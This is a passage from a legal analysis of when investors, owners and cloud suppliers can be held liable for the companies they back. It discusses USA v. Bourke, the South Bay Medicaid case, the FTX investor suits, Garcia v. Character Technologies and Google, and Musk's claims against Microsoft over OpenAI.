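Kennedy also objected that the willful blindness doctrine is unnecessary, because a jury can often infer actual knowledge from attempts to avoid the evidence. If he is right, the disagreement matters less in practice than it seems. *Global-Tech* interprets a federal patent statute, and a state court could decide that willful blindness is not enough for aiding and abetting. But the plaintiff could still show the jury an email in which the partner tells the start-up not to send the results, and ask it to infer actual knowledge from that.

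### What Bourke had heard

Bourke co-founded the accessories company Dooney & Bourke. In the mid-1990s he met Viktor Kozeny, a businessman whom *Fortune* magazine called the "Pirate of Prague" in an article about fraud in the sale of Czech state companies. Azerbaijan was starting a similar sale. Its government gave each citizen a book of vouchers, which people could trade and use to bid for shares in state companies. Kozeny set up a company called Oily Rock to buy the vouchers, and his employees spent about $200 million on them in cash that they flew in on private jets.

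Kozeny wanted to buy SOCAR, the state oil company, but only the president could put it up for sale, and observers thought he probably wouldn't. According to Judge Rosemary Pooler's appeals court opinion in *USA v. Bourke* (2011), Kozeny tried to make a sale more likely by agreeing to pay officials, including the president, an "entry fee" of $8 million to $12 million. The officials would also receive two-thirds of Oily Rock's vouchers, and with them two-thirds of the profits, without investing anything.

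Through a company called Blueport, Bourke and other Americans he recruited put roughly $8 million into Oily Rock. Prosecutors had a good deal of evidence that he knew what he was buying into:

- Kozeny's lawyer, Hans Bodmer, testified that he explained the scheme to Bourke on a walk in Baku, Azerbaijan's capital, in early 1998.
- Bourke asked the employee who delivered the cash whether Kozeny had "given them enough money".
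- In mid-1998, Kozeny and Bodmer told Bourke that Oily Rock would issue another 300 million shares and transfer them to the officials.

The prosecution's main theory was actual knowledge, but parts of the evidence for it were weak. Prosecutors had to concede that at least one conversation could not have happened on the date Bodmer gave. In a memo, a colleague of Bodmer's recorded the walk in Baku but also wrote that nobody at their firm had specific knowledge of corrupt payments. The trial judge kept the second statement from the jury because it reflected the colleague's own understanding, not Bodmer's. Given these weaknesses, prosecutors benefited from a second theory that did not depend on what Bodmer had told Bourke.

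### The recorded call

Pooler considered the strongest evidence of willful blindness to be a recording of a phone conference on May 18, 1999 between Bourke, his fellow investor Richard Friedman and their lawyers. Bourke asked what would happen if someone at Kozeny's investment bank mentioned over dinner that they had paid off an official. "You got knowledge of it," he said. "What do you do with that?" He also asked whether the others thought people did business at arm's length in that part of the world. One of his lawyers testified to telling Bourke that he could not just look the other way if he thought someone might be paying bribes.

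The call is less conclusive than it sounds. It took place in spring 1999, and Kozeny had given up on SOCAR by the end of 1998, so the jury had to infer from it what Bourke had believed months earlier, when the payments were made. Much of what Bourke said was also hypothetical, about deals in Iran or Kazakhstan.

Bourke's earlier dealings with his lawyers seem more telling. In 1998, after a trip to Baku, he asked them how to limit his liability under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, and brought up bribes himself. They warned him that a link to corrupt practices could expose investors to liability. He and Friedman then agreed to form a separate company to shield American investors from liability for corrupt payments. Bourke joined the boards of two new American advisory companies instead of Oily Rock's board. Pooler wrote that this let Bourke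 take part in the investment without acquiring actual knowledge of what Oily Rock was doing.

### What the jury had to find

The trial judge read the jury the bribery statute's definition of knowledge, under which a person knows of a circumstance if they are aware of it or firmly believe it exists. She then explained that the jury could also find knowledge if Bourke suspected the bribes, realized they were highly probable, and held back from confirming them "because he wanted to be able to deny knowledge". It could not find knowledge if he had merely been negligent, or if he actually believed the deal was legal.

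This test was stricter in one respect than the one the Supreme Court adopted two years later, because the jury had to find a motive as well as an act of avoidance. But it may have been looser on what counts as avoidance. Pooler quoted an earlier ruling, *United States v. Svoboda*, that circumstances can be so overwhelmingly suspicious that a failure to question them is itself proof of avoidance. An investor might therefore be willfully blind without having told anyone to withhold information. Alito had cited *Svoboda* among the decisions that share his two requirements, so he apparently saw no conflict, but it is hard to say how suspicious the circumstances must be before failing to ask counts as a deliberate act.

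Prosecutors also used the due diligence of Texas Pacific Group, an investment firm that had considered joining the deal and sent two people to look into it. Carrie Wheeler had traveled to Azerbaijan with Bourke. James Rossman, a lawyer, went to Switzerland to question Bodmer, who gave him documents and discussed the Azerbaijani shareholders. Rossman advised that Oily Rock was "a dumb investment", partly because so little was known about the other shareholders and partly because of possible bribery, and Texas Pacific did not invest.

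Bourke objected that this invited the jury to convict him for being less careful than a professional. The appeals court disagreed, because he had been on the same trip as Wheeler and could have asked Bodmer the same questions. In an earlier case, the court had ruled out evidence of what third parties knew when prosecutors could not explain how the defendant would have learned it. The trial judge had refused to let Bourke call an investment officer from Columbia University, which had invested through a hedge fund. That officer had not gone to Azerbaijan or met Kozeny, so his due diligence was a poor comparison.

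This could matter a lot in AI funding rounds, where several investors may consider the same developer. Suppose a rival fund asked the medicine start-up for its dosing tests, read them and decided not to invest. That would not prove the first fund knew about the tests. But if the first fund had access to the same files, already suspected the results were terrible and chose not to open them, the rival's report would be strong evidence of what the first fund was avoiding.

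The jury convicted Bourke of conspiracy and of lying to the FBI, and acquitted him of conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors had dropped the bribery charge shortly before the trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2009). To convict him of conspiracy, the jurors had to find that he knew the scheme's aim and intended to help achieve it. Willful blindness could prove only the knowledge. The intent requirement limits how widely the case applies. Bourke needed the president to approve the sale, and the bribes were meant to get that approval. The medicine start-up's fund, by contrast, profits from chatbot sales and gains nothing from a wrong dose, although it may gain from a launch that skips the tests.

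The verdict does not show whether the jurors thought Bourke knew about the bribes or thought he avoided finding out. His second conviction, for falsely telling the FBI that he was unaware of any transfers to the officials, suggests they thought he knew. The appeals court upheld that conviction based on witnesses who said they had told him.

### The clinics and their owner

H.I.G. had less room to claim that it was unsure. In 2012 it used a holding company it controlled to buy South Bay, a for-profit company that ran at least 17 mental health facilities in Massachusetts. H.I.G. employees held most of the seats on the holding company's board, and South Bay's founder, Peter Scanlon, and its new chief executive, Kevin Sheehan, held the other two.

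Most of South Bay's patients were on MassHealth, the state's Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance to people on low incomes. MassHealth would pay for therapy by an unlicensed clinician only if a qualified, licensed one supervised the work. Many of South Bay's supervisors were unlicensed too. Christine Martino-Fleming, who trained the staff, sued in 2015 on the government's behalf, as the False Claims Act allows whistleblowers to do.

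According to the evidence in Judge Patti Saris's ruling in *United States ex rel. Martino-Fleming v. South Bay Mental Health Centers* (2021), some warnings reached only the clinics' managers, while others reached board members from H.I.G., including Steven Loose and Nicholas Scola.

| Date | Warning | Who received it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2012, before the purchase | An outside expert found no serious compliance issues but noted "poor quality of supervision" | H.I.G. and Sheehan |
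| 2012 to 2014 | The director of outpatient care asked at least ten times how South Bay would comply with the supervision rules | Sheehan |
| May 2014 | A staff working group recommended hiring more licensed supervisors | Managers; Scola also learned of the recommendation |
| July 2016 | Consultants reported that staff thought little had changed since 2014 | Sheehan, Loose and Scola |
| 2016 | An executive forwarded a 2014 report, based on a survey, that 70% of supervisors were unlicensed, and called it "still relevant" | Loose and Scola |

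The defendants argued that the staff had been worried about turnover and training, not about breaking MassHealth's rules, and that those rules were ambiguous. The director of outpatient care testified that she had never told Sheehan that South Bay was violating the rules. The seller had also promised in the purchase agreement that South Bay was complying with health care law.

### Recklessness is enough

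Saris was ruling on motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to determine before trial whether the evidence leaves anything for a jury to decide. She had to ask whether a reasonable jury could accept the whistleblower's account, not which of the two accounts was true.

The False Claims Act makes a person liable for knowingly causing someone to submit a false bill to the government. "Knowingly" is much broader here than in ordinary English, and covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it. Because reckless disregard is enough, a plaintiff does not have to prove that an investor believed the bills were false or took steps to avoid finding out.

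On that standard, Saris thought the evidence against H.I.G. was sufficient. Loose had testified that he understood Medicaid had licensing requirements. The director of outpatient care said she had explained the supervision rule at a meeting with H.I.G. There was also evidence that people had told Scola and Loose about the shortage of licensed supervisors. Saris attributed what Scola and Loose knew to H.I.G. under a Massachusetts rule about directors and officers with substantial control of a company. In the same way, a court may attribute to a fund what its partner reads in a start-up's board papers.

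She did not rely on the report that H.I.G. received before the purchase. Its comment about weak supervision was a fairly mild warning in a generally favorable report, and H.I.G. did not yet own the clinics. The later warnings were more specific and more frequent, and they reached people who could act on them.

The other elements of the claim were also easier to prove than they would be against most AI backers. The plaintiffs had to show that the violation mattered to MassHealth's decision to pay. An appeals court had already ruled that violations of these licensing and supervision rules mattered, and Saris made an exception only for minor breaches. She also found the main rules clear enough that a jury could call it reckless to ignore them. A fund accused of ignoring a developer's short testing schedule could more plausibly say nobody had told it how long testing should take.

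The act applies only where government money is involved, but AI developers sell to governments. Suppose the medicine start-up sold its chatbot to a state health program and certified in each bill that it had tested doses for six weeks. The fund's partner, who knew about the four days of testing but had heard nothing about results, would have a good defense to aiding and abetting in Florida. That defense would be much weaker under the False Claims Act if the partner also knew about the certification and the plaintiff could show that the fund had helped cause the bills.

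### The power to fix it

H.I.G. argued that it could not have caused the false bills because its people took no part in preparing them. Saris had already held in 2018 that it would be enough for an owner to be directly involved in the billing process, or to knowingly approve an existing policy of false billing by rejecting recommendations to bring the company into compliance.

She now found enough evidence for a jury. Scola and Loose had learned in 2016 that South Bay had not carried out the 2014 recommendations. H.I.G. "had the power to fix the regulatory violations" through its board seats and failed to use it. She applied similar reasoning to Scanlon, whose responsibility ended in December 2014, when he left and could no longer stop the bills.

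In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, by contrast, the Supreme Court gave very little weight to the platforms' failure to remove ISIS. The South Bay case differs partly because its statute covers people who cause a false claim, and partly because the board had more control. Twitter could close an account but could not tell ISIS what to do, whereas the board could have told South Bay to hire licensed supervisors.

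An acquirer that owns an AI developer outright is in much the same position as H.I.G. A venture fund with one of seven board seats has less control, because it can object to a launch but cannot stop it alone. Saris did not consider whether the power to withhold the next round of funding would count. A plaintiff would probably argue that it does, since that power can be greater than a vote when a developer is about to run out of money.

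Five months after the ruling, the defendants agreed to pay $25 million. H.I.G.'s share was $19.95 million, Scanlon's $5 million and Sheehan's $50,000, according to *Private Equity Firm and Co-Defendants to Pay $25 Million*, by the whistleblower's lawyers at Waters Kraus. Nate Raymond of Reuters reported that the defendants did not admit wrongdoing. South Bay, which sent the bills, had settled in 2018 for $4 million, about a fifth of the share of its owner, H.I.G. It later filed for bankruptcy, according to *Landmark Qui Tam Recovery*, a law-firm note on the case that also reports the 2018 settlement.

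The law firm Sidley described the ruling as the first at this stage of a case to hold that a private equity fund can have the required knowledge and cause false claims. However, it is one trial judge's decision, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled. Other private equity owners have settled False Claims Act cases. ICD10monitor's *$25 Million Medicaid Settlement Reached over Violations of False Claims Act* mentions one settlement in 2019 over kickbacks at a pharmacy and another in 2020 over the promotion of medical devices for unapproved uses in children. These settlements show that owners take the risk seriously, but they don't establish what a court would have decided.

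### On the board and off it

These two cases leave it unclear whether an AI investor is safer on a company's board or off it. Prosecutors used Bourke's decision to stay off Oily Rock's board against him, while the whistleblower in the South Bay case relied on the fact that H.I.G. had filled most of the seats on the board above South Bay.

The two results are consistent, though. Investors stay off boards for many innocent reasons, such as the cost of the work or the rules on competition. Bourke's decision to stay off looked bad because he had just asked his lawyers about bribes. H.I.G.'s board seats were evidence both that its people had received the warnings and that they had the votes to respond. If they had ordered South Bay to stop billing for badly supervised therapy until it had enough licensed supervisors, those seats would have been H.I.G.'s best defense.

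An observer's seat comes somewhere in between. The observer may read the same papers as the directors, so the investor can learn the same things, but the observer has no vote. On Saris's reasoning, the lack of a vote makes it harder to show that the investor caused anything. It does much less to protect the investor from a claim of aiding and abetting, which depends on what the investor knew and how it helped.

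### FTX and the investors who missed the fraud

Bourke and H.I.G. both had specific warnings. Many investors in failed companies just did not look very hard. Several lawsuits over the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which cost customers billions of dollars, test whether poor due diligence can amount to knowledge.

In February 2023 the law firm Robbins Geller (2023) sued the venture capital firms Sequoia, Thoma Bravo and Paradigm on behalf of FTX customers. The complaint accused them of promoting FTX with false and misleading statements to attract customers and raise the value of their own stakes. This claim is mainly about what the investors said in public rather than a failure to investigate. By August 2025 the customers' proposed new complaint in *In re FTX Cryptocurrency Exchange Collapse Litigation* listed eight American venture firms as defendants, including Tiger Global,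 Ribbit Capital and Altimeter.

The litigation's clearest ruling on due diligence concerns a different group, the celebrities who advertised FTX. Quartz's *FTX Celebs Not Liable, Judge Rules* reported the customers' complaint that none of the celebrities had "performed any due diligence" before promoting it. In May 2025 Judge K. Michael Moore dismissed most of the claims against the celebrities. Baker McKenzie's *Tom Brady, Larry David, Gisele Bundchen and Other Celebrities Partially Let Off* (2025) explains that five of the counts were for aiding and abetting fraud and conversion (treating someone else's property as one's own). Both require actual knowledge, and Moore found it insufficient that there were red flags the celebrities should have seen. They may have been "uninformed, negligent, or even reckless", he wrote, but the customers had not plausibly alleged that the celebrities knew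 of the fraud, according to Front Office Sports' *Brady, Curry, Ohtani Get Most Claims Dropped in FTX Endorser Suit*.

Moore let securities claims under Florida and Oklahoma law continue. Bloomberg Law's *FTX-Linked Celebrities, Influencers Sidestep Most Claims* reported that the claims he dismissed had mostly failed for lack of fraudulent intent or actual knowledge. A plaintiff who would struggle to prove knowledge therefore has good reason to look for a statute that does not require it.

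The ruling decided nothing about the venture firms, but they will surely rely on it. If recklessness is not enough against a celebrity, it should not be enough against an investor facing the same kind of claim. But the evidence differs, because a quarterback who filmed an advertisement probably never saw FTX's accounts, while a venture firm normally asks for them before it invests. Its files might show that it never noticed a problem, which would look like negligence, or that an analyst spotted one and a partner decided to go ahead, which could prove knowledge. This is uncomfortable, because under an actual-knowledge rule a firm that investigated properly can be easier to sue than one that didn't bother.

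Moore has been more receptive to new claims against Fenwick & West, a law firm that worked closely with FTX as an adviser. The firm's *FTX Crypto Exchange Collapse Litigation Motion in Opposition for Leave to Amend* (2025) argued that the customers were trying to get around the May ruling. In November 2025, Moore allowed the customers to add the claims after they pointed to new information about what the firm had allegedly done, as Arnold reported in *Fenwick & West Must Face New Claims In FTX Crypto MDL* (2025). His decision lets them file the claims but does not establish that the firm is liable.

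## Google and Character.AI: a cloud supplier sued over a chatbot

Megan Garcia sued Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. She had stronger grounds for alleging knowledge than the FTX customers, who could not plausibly allege that the celebrities knew of the fraud. Google's own researchers had written about the dangers of chatbots, and Google had once employed Character.AI's two founders. In May 2025 Judge Ann Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including the ones against Google. The ruling shows what a plaintiff has to allege about a backer's knowledge, but the defendants settled before trial, so no court decided what Google actually knew.

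### Out of Google and back again

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation. According to Garcia's complaint, they wanted to release it to the public in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The complaint alleges that Google encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology, but that they began working on their own company while still at Google. They left and founded Character Technologies in November 2021, and launched Character.AI about a year later.

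The two sides disagreed about whether Character.AI's model came from Google. Garcia alleged "on information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge, that Google had invented and initially built it. Shazeer denied this in a sworn declaration. He said his company had built a new model that drew on research he had published while at Google, but used none of Google's trade secrets, proprietary code or data. Garcia attached the declaration, with other court papers, to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her statement to a Senate subcommittee.

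In May 2023, Character Technologies agreed to buy computing power from Google Cloud. According to Conway's order, Google received in exchange a convertible note, a debt that can turn into shares. Insurance Journal (2025) instead reports that Google got the note for an investment it made in addition to the cloud deal. Either way, Google had a financial stake in its customer. Shazeer swore that his company chose Google after considering another provider, and that it had bought the vast majority of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023.

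On August 2, 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive license to its model. Google rehired both founders, hired several other key employees and gave up its note. Garcia alleged that this left "a shell of a company". Her lawyers later argued that the start-up had let Shazeer and Google get around Google's safeguards while keeping the option to take the technology back. Shazeer contradicted this in a sworn account, saying that he did not consider returning to Google until about November 2023 and that he also talked to Meta, OpenAI and xAI before deciding.

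Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died in February 2024 (the order misprints the year as 2025). The cloud agreement was therefore in force for most of the time he used the app, but the $2.7 billion deal came about five months after his death and could not have contributed to it. The deal is also weak evidence of what Google knew while Sewell was alive. Shazeer presumably knew a great deal about Character.AI in 2023, but he was running Character Technologies then, so it would be hard to attribute his knowledge to Google.

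### Three claims, three standards

Garcia's main claims against Google required different amounts of knowledge:

| Claim | What Garcia had to show about Google's knowledge |
| --- | --- |
| Aiding and abetting | It actually knew that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product |
| Negligence | A reasonable company in its position would have foreseen the harm |
| Defective component | Nothing |

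The negligence claim looks much easier to prove than aiding and abetting. Garcia argued that the defendants knew, or with reasonable care would have known, that their chatbot would harm her son, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. But a company is negligent only if it owed the victim a duty of care. Conway found that the defendants owed one because they had created a foreseeable risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public". She did not distinguish Google from the other defendants, and Google denied that it had made or distributed the app. If Google only rented out chips and held a note, her reasoning doesn't really apply to it.

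Google objected that Garcia's lawyers treated all the defendants as one entity in five of the eight claims against it. Conway agreed that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but thought it gave each defendant fair notice. At a later stage, Garcia would have needed evidence that Google itself took part in the release.

All the defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Conway said she was not prepared to hold that so early in the case. The argument would have helped Google as much as the developer, because a backer can't aid and abet something the developer had a constitutional right to do.

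### Google as the maker of a part

In Florida, a company that makes a component can be liable for harm done by the finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and this made the product defective. The company does not have to know about the defect in either case.

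The component in Garcia's theory was the language model. Conway distinguished between supplying a component and inspiring one. If Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public, Google would not have supplied anything. Conway compared this to an earlier case in which a generic drug manufacturer had copied brand-name companies' labels, and the court refused to treat the labels as a component those companies had supplied. But Garcia alleged that Google had itself contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's design.

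Garcia pointed to the cloud service to show that Google had participated in the integration. She alleged that without Google's chips, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Conway thought this involvement was enough, and contrasted it with a case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case held that the manufacturer had not substantially participated in integrating the seats into the car. It is not obvious why renting out chips involves a company more deeply in a product's design than jointly designing part of it.

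The claim also looks vulnerable on the facts. Character.AI was already on the web in 2022, when, according to Shazeer, Microsoft and Oracle supplied most of its computing power. If so, it was a product before Google supplied the chips. And if his account of the model is right, it may have contained no Google component. But Shazeer was a defendant with an obvious interest in saying so. Garcia's lawyers had started to question him under oath, though redactions hide much of what he told them.

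In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson strongly disagreed with the ruling, called Google and Character.AI "entirely separate" and denied that Google had created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman read the order as suggesting that a company that lets others build on its models could be strictly liable for any resulting harm. He worried that this would encourage such companies to offer only their own products. His reading probably overstates the ruling, because a plaintiff still has to show that the model was defective or that its maker substantially participated in integrating it. But a cloud company that also licenses its own models faces more legal risk than one that only rents out chips, because the defect that Garcia attributed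 to the component was the model's human-like manner, which a chip supplier has no part in.

### Does knowing LaMDA mean knowing Character.AI?

Google argued that the aiding-and-abetting claim should fail because nobody can aid and abet a strict product liability wrong. An aider and abettor has to know about the wrong, while a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defect it didn't know about. Conway disagreed, because a plaintiff can still prove that the helper knew the product was defective, even if she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer knew. Google could therefore be liable for aiding and abetting only if it knew about the defect, even though the developer could be liable without knowing.

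To show what Google knew, Garcia alleged that internal Google reports had revealed LaMDA's defects and that several employees had researched the dangers of the company's models. One concern was that users would "ascribe too much meaning to the text" because people naturally assume that someone is behind the words. Conway held that these allegations, if true, showed more than ignored red flags and could support an inference of actual knowledge.

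This is a bigger inference than the ones in the bank cases she relied on. There, Wells Fargo's staff had investigated the fraudsters' own accounts. In one of the cases, the plaintiff alleged that the bank had also received a request for information from another bank and a warning letter. Google's research was about its own model, so a jury would have to infer that Google knew both that Character.AI's new model had the same dangers and that Character Technologies had not fixed them.

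The first inference is fairly reasonable. The same two engineers worked on both chatbots, and Garcia's account of what happened to Sewell, who seemed to have fallen in love with a character, is close to what the researchers had feared. If Google did refuse to release LaMDA for safety reasons, it would have trouble claiming that it saw no danger in a similar chatbot made by the same people.

But a company can refuse to release a product without thinking it is defective. The complaint itself alleged that chatbots posed "brand safety risks" that Google was unwilling to take, and a company with a valuable reputation might hold back one that a start-up could reasonably sell.

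The second inference is weaker. Goldman pointed out that Conway could not consider evidence about what Google did to correct the problem after 2021, or what Character Technologies changed after the founders left. Google might have believed that one of the companies had dealt with the researchers' concerns. Under an actual-knowledge rule, that belief would be a defense even if it was wrong, so Goldman thought such evidence could change the result at summary judgment.

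Garcia's lawyers later argued in court papers that the founders had left Google precisely to avoid its precautions, and quoted Shazeer saying in an interview that the new company wanted to "launch as fast as we can". If Google's managers knew this was why the founders had left, they had less reason to assume that anyone had fixed the problem. But the papers were about whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over Shazeer, so they mostly concern his state of mind. Shazeer's lawyers had already told the court that he left because he saw an opportunity to advance the industry, and that safety concerns and Google's policies had nothing to do with it.

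Another difficulty is that many of the alleged defects were in the app, not the model. Garcia complained that Character.AI did not check users' ages, had no reporting mechanism and did not let users exclude indecent content. Google could not have learned any of this from research on LaMDA. Only one of the design defects that Conway listed, the characters' human mannerisms, closely matches the researchers' warnings. This matters because Conway treated Character.AI as a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims were about defects in the app, not the ideas or expressions within it. Google might have noticed the missing age checks because people could download Character.AI from Google's app store, but Conway did not rely on that.

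The lawyers also filed a declaration by Timnit Gebru, who had co-led an AI ethics team at Google. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she co-wrote in 2020, warned that applications that convincingly imitate humans bring a "risk of extreme harms". Gebru says that Google asked her to take her name off the paper and then fired her, and that almost 2,700 Google employees opposed the decision. This is good evidence that many people at Google had heard the warning. But the paper was published in 2021 and was about large language models in general, so engineers at Microsoft and Oracle could have read it too. If reading it were enough to give a company actual knowledge that its customers' chatbots were defective, every backer with a research department would have that knowledge.

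Garcia's lawsuit did not name Microsoft, Oracle or Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that led Character Technologies' $150 million funding round in March 2023. Google differed from these companies in its history with the founders and their earlier model.

Conway's inference seems acceptable for a motion to dismiss, but it would be weak evidence at trial. Knowing that its own model is dangerous gives a company very good reason to ask questions about a similar one, but Florida law treats that only as a red flag, not as knowledge.

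Evidence about Character.AI itself would have been much stronger than the research on LaMDA. Garcia also claimed that Google had been unjustly enriched, partly because it allegedly had access to user data, including Sewell's. Conway let that claim continue but noted that the allegation might prove untrue. If Google employees had read conversations like Sewell's in 2023, while Google was supplying the computing power, Garcia would not have needed the LaMDA research. Nor would she have needed it if she had messages from the cloud negotiations that discussed the app's effect on children.

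### A service catered to one customer

Garcia also had to show that Google gave substantial assistance. The platforms in *Taamneh* had treated ISIS like any other user. Conway thought Google's cloud service was different because only "highly sophisticated parties" could buy it and Google had tailored it to Character Technologies' needs. Conway also mentioned the amount of help, how long it lasted and the close relationship between the companies, which are among the factors in *Halberstam*.

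Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), disputed this reasoning in a proposed brief. They quoted Google's argument that Garcia had not alleged "anything more than a general service". In their view, the supposed customization appeared to mean only that Character Technologies had chosen and configured tools from Google's public catalog, as any business customer does. They warned that the same logic could make companies that process payments or deliver web pages liable, even though these companies cannot review what all their customers do. Goldman expected that the facts about the cloud service could look quite different at summary judgment.

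The groups are right that selling only to sophisticated buyers doesn't make a service special, because most business software is sold that way. Their comparison with a payment processor is less convincing. A payment processor may have thousands of customers it knows nothing about, whereas Google accepted a note from Character.AI and had employed its founders.

Conway did not reconsider her ruling. In July 2025 she refused four requests to file outside briefs, which she thought would not help her decide whether to allow an early appeal, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). A week later, MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reported that she had also refused to allow the appeal. She reasoned that the case would go on even if the defendants won the appeal, and that the appeals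 court would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations. As a result, no higher court reviewed her reading of *Taamneh*.

The Supreme Court decided *Cox* ten months after Conway's order. The tailoring test in *Cox* is whether a company designed its service for the infringement, whereas Conway had asked whether Google tailored its service to the customer. Under the *Cox* test, this part of her reasoning would look much weaker, because Google's chips could just as easily have run a version of Character.AI that checked ages and stopped romantic conversations with children.

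Garcia would have had a decent reply, because Cox's subscribers used the internet for many lawful purposes, while Character Technologies presumably used most of its computing power to build and run the product she called defective. But the *Cox* test depends on what a service is designed for, and the customer's actual use would matter less.

Since *Cox* does not bind Florida courts outside copyright, Garcia could still have relied on the note, the length of the deal and the companies' shared history. But her proof of knowledge was not strong enough to make up for weak proof of assistance, so her aiding-and-abetting claim could well have failed if she had also lost the tailoring argument.

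### Settled before trial

Garcia filed a new complaint in July 2025 that added detail to the aiding-and-abetting claims, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). In August, Shazeer again asked Conway to dismiss him from the case. His lawyers argued that even if he had founded the company to avoid Google's safety rules, this would not be the kind of improper conduct that lets a court hold a shareholder responsible for the company's acts. The parties had until May 2026 to finish gathering evidence.

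In January 2026 they agreed in principle to settle. KION reported that the agreement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. According to Dawn, the agreement still needed to be finalized and approved by the courts. Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

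The settlement is weak evidence that Google thought it would lose. A company might well pay to avoid a public trial over a child's death, especially when the two founders work for it again. The case does show that a family can get a backer to settle without first proving what the backer knew. That matters more now that Character.AI has gone bankrupt, as Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

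*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a case summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing Sewell's parents, describes the ruling as a path forward for claims against technology companies that provide "funds and digital infrastructure" for harmful products. The ruling may apply more narrowly, because Conway relied on Google's research into an earlier model by the same engineers, and few investors or cloud suppliers have that kind of history with a developer.

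Most other chatbot lawsuits are about the defendant's own chatbot. The families suing OpenAI blame ChatGPT, and Google also faces a suit over Gemini. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple accuse Google of negligently putting a dangerous version of Gemini on school laptops, where their 13-year-old daughter used it. Because Google made Gemini, the couple do not have to prove what Google knew about another company's product.

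## Microsoft and OpenAI: what a partner's own records can prove

Garcia had to infer what Google knew about Character.AI from research on a different model. Elon Musk had better evidence when he sued Microsoft over its partnership with OpenAI, because he had Microsoft's own emails and meeting notes. In January 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that this evidence was strong enough for a jury to consider whether Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach a duty to its donors. The jury never reached that question because it found that Musk had sued too late.

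Musk's case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, not about safety. But the estate of a woman whose son killed her says in another lawsuit that Microsoft approved a version of ChatGPT knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. Similar records could prove or disprove that claim.

### Investor, cloud supplier and licensee

Microsoft took an interest in OpenAI from the beginning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent OpenAI's introductory blog post to other executives a day after the founders set up the organization in December 2015. In 2016 Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing power in exchange for being named as a sponsor.

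OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and it moved its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described the later deals in her ruling of January 15, 2026, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could get back | License |
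| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive right to commercialize one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Wider rights to commercialize OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | Wider rights again |

Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024, bringing its total to the $13.75 billion that the FTC staff reported. In September 2025 the two companies signed a nonbinding memorandum that would let Microsoft convert its investments into shares in the subsidiary's successor.

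The 2019 deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. Microsoft agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, and added capacity under the later deals. OpenAI could not make the licensed model open source during Microsoft's one-year license, a restriction that conflicted directly with what Musk said he had been promised.

### What Musk had to prove

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. If so, his gifts formed a charitable trust, and OpenAI had to use them for that purpose. Musk accused OpenAI and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of breaching the trust, and Microsoft of aiding and abetting them. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations had no conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals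 $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

California's test for aiding and abetting a breach of duty is much like Florida's. The helper must give substantial assistance or encouragement and have actual knowledge of the specific wrong. A "hunch that something fishy was going on" is not enough, but a plaintiff can rely on circumstantial evidence that the helper "must have known".

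"Must have known" is easy to confuse with "should have known". Suppose the medicine start-up's failed dosing tests were in the board papers. If the fund's partner never opened the papers, he was careless and should have known about the tests. If he wrote comments on the page with the results, he must have known, because the comments prove that he actually did, whatever he says later.

Gonzalez Rogers took the phrase from a case about whether a bank owed someone a duty of care, so a future defendant could argue that it doesn't apply to aiding and abetting. That argument probably wouldn't help much, because courts accept circumstantial evidence anyway.

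Microsoft contested only the knowledge requirement, so the ruling does not settle whether investing in a developer and supplying its computing power counts as substantial assistance. That question was difficult in Garcia's case against Google.

Microsoft also argued that it could not have intended to help with a breach it did not know about. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California has no separate intent requirement, and that the helper only has to intend the actions that help. This could matter a great deal to an AI investor like the fund, whose best argument under *Taamneh* was that it never wanted a toddler to get the wrong dose. In California, it may be enough that the fund meant to pay for the launch and knew that launching was wrongful.

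### The emails, the notes and the restructuring plans

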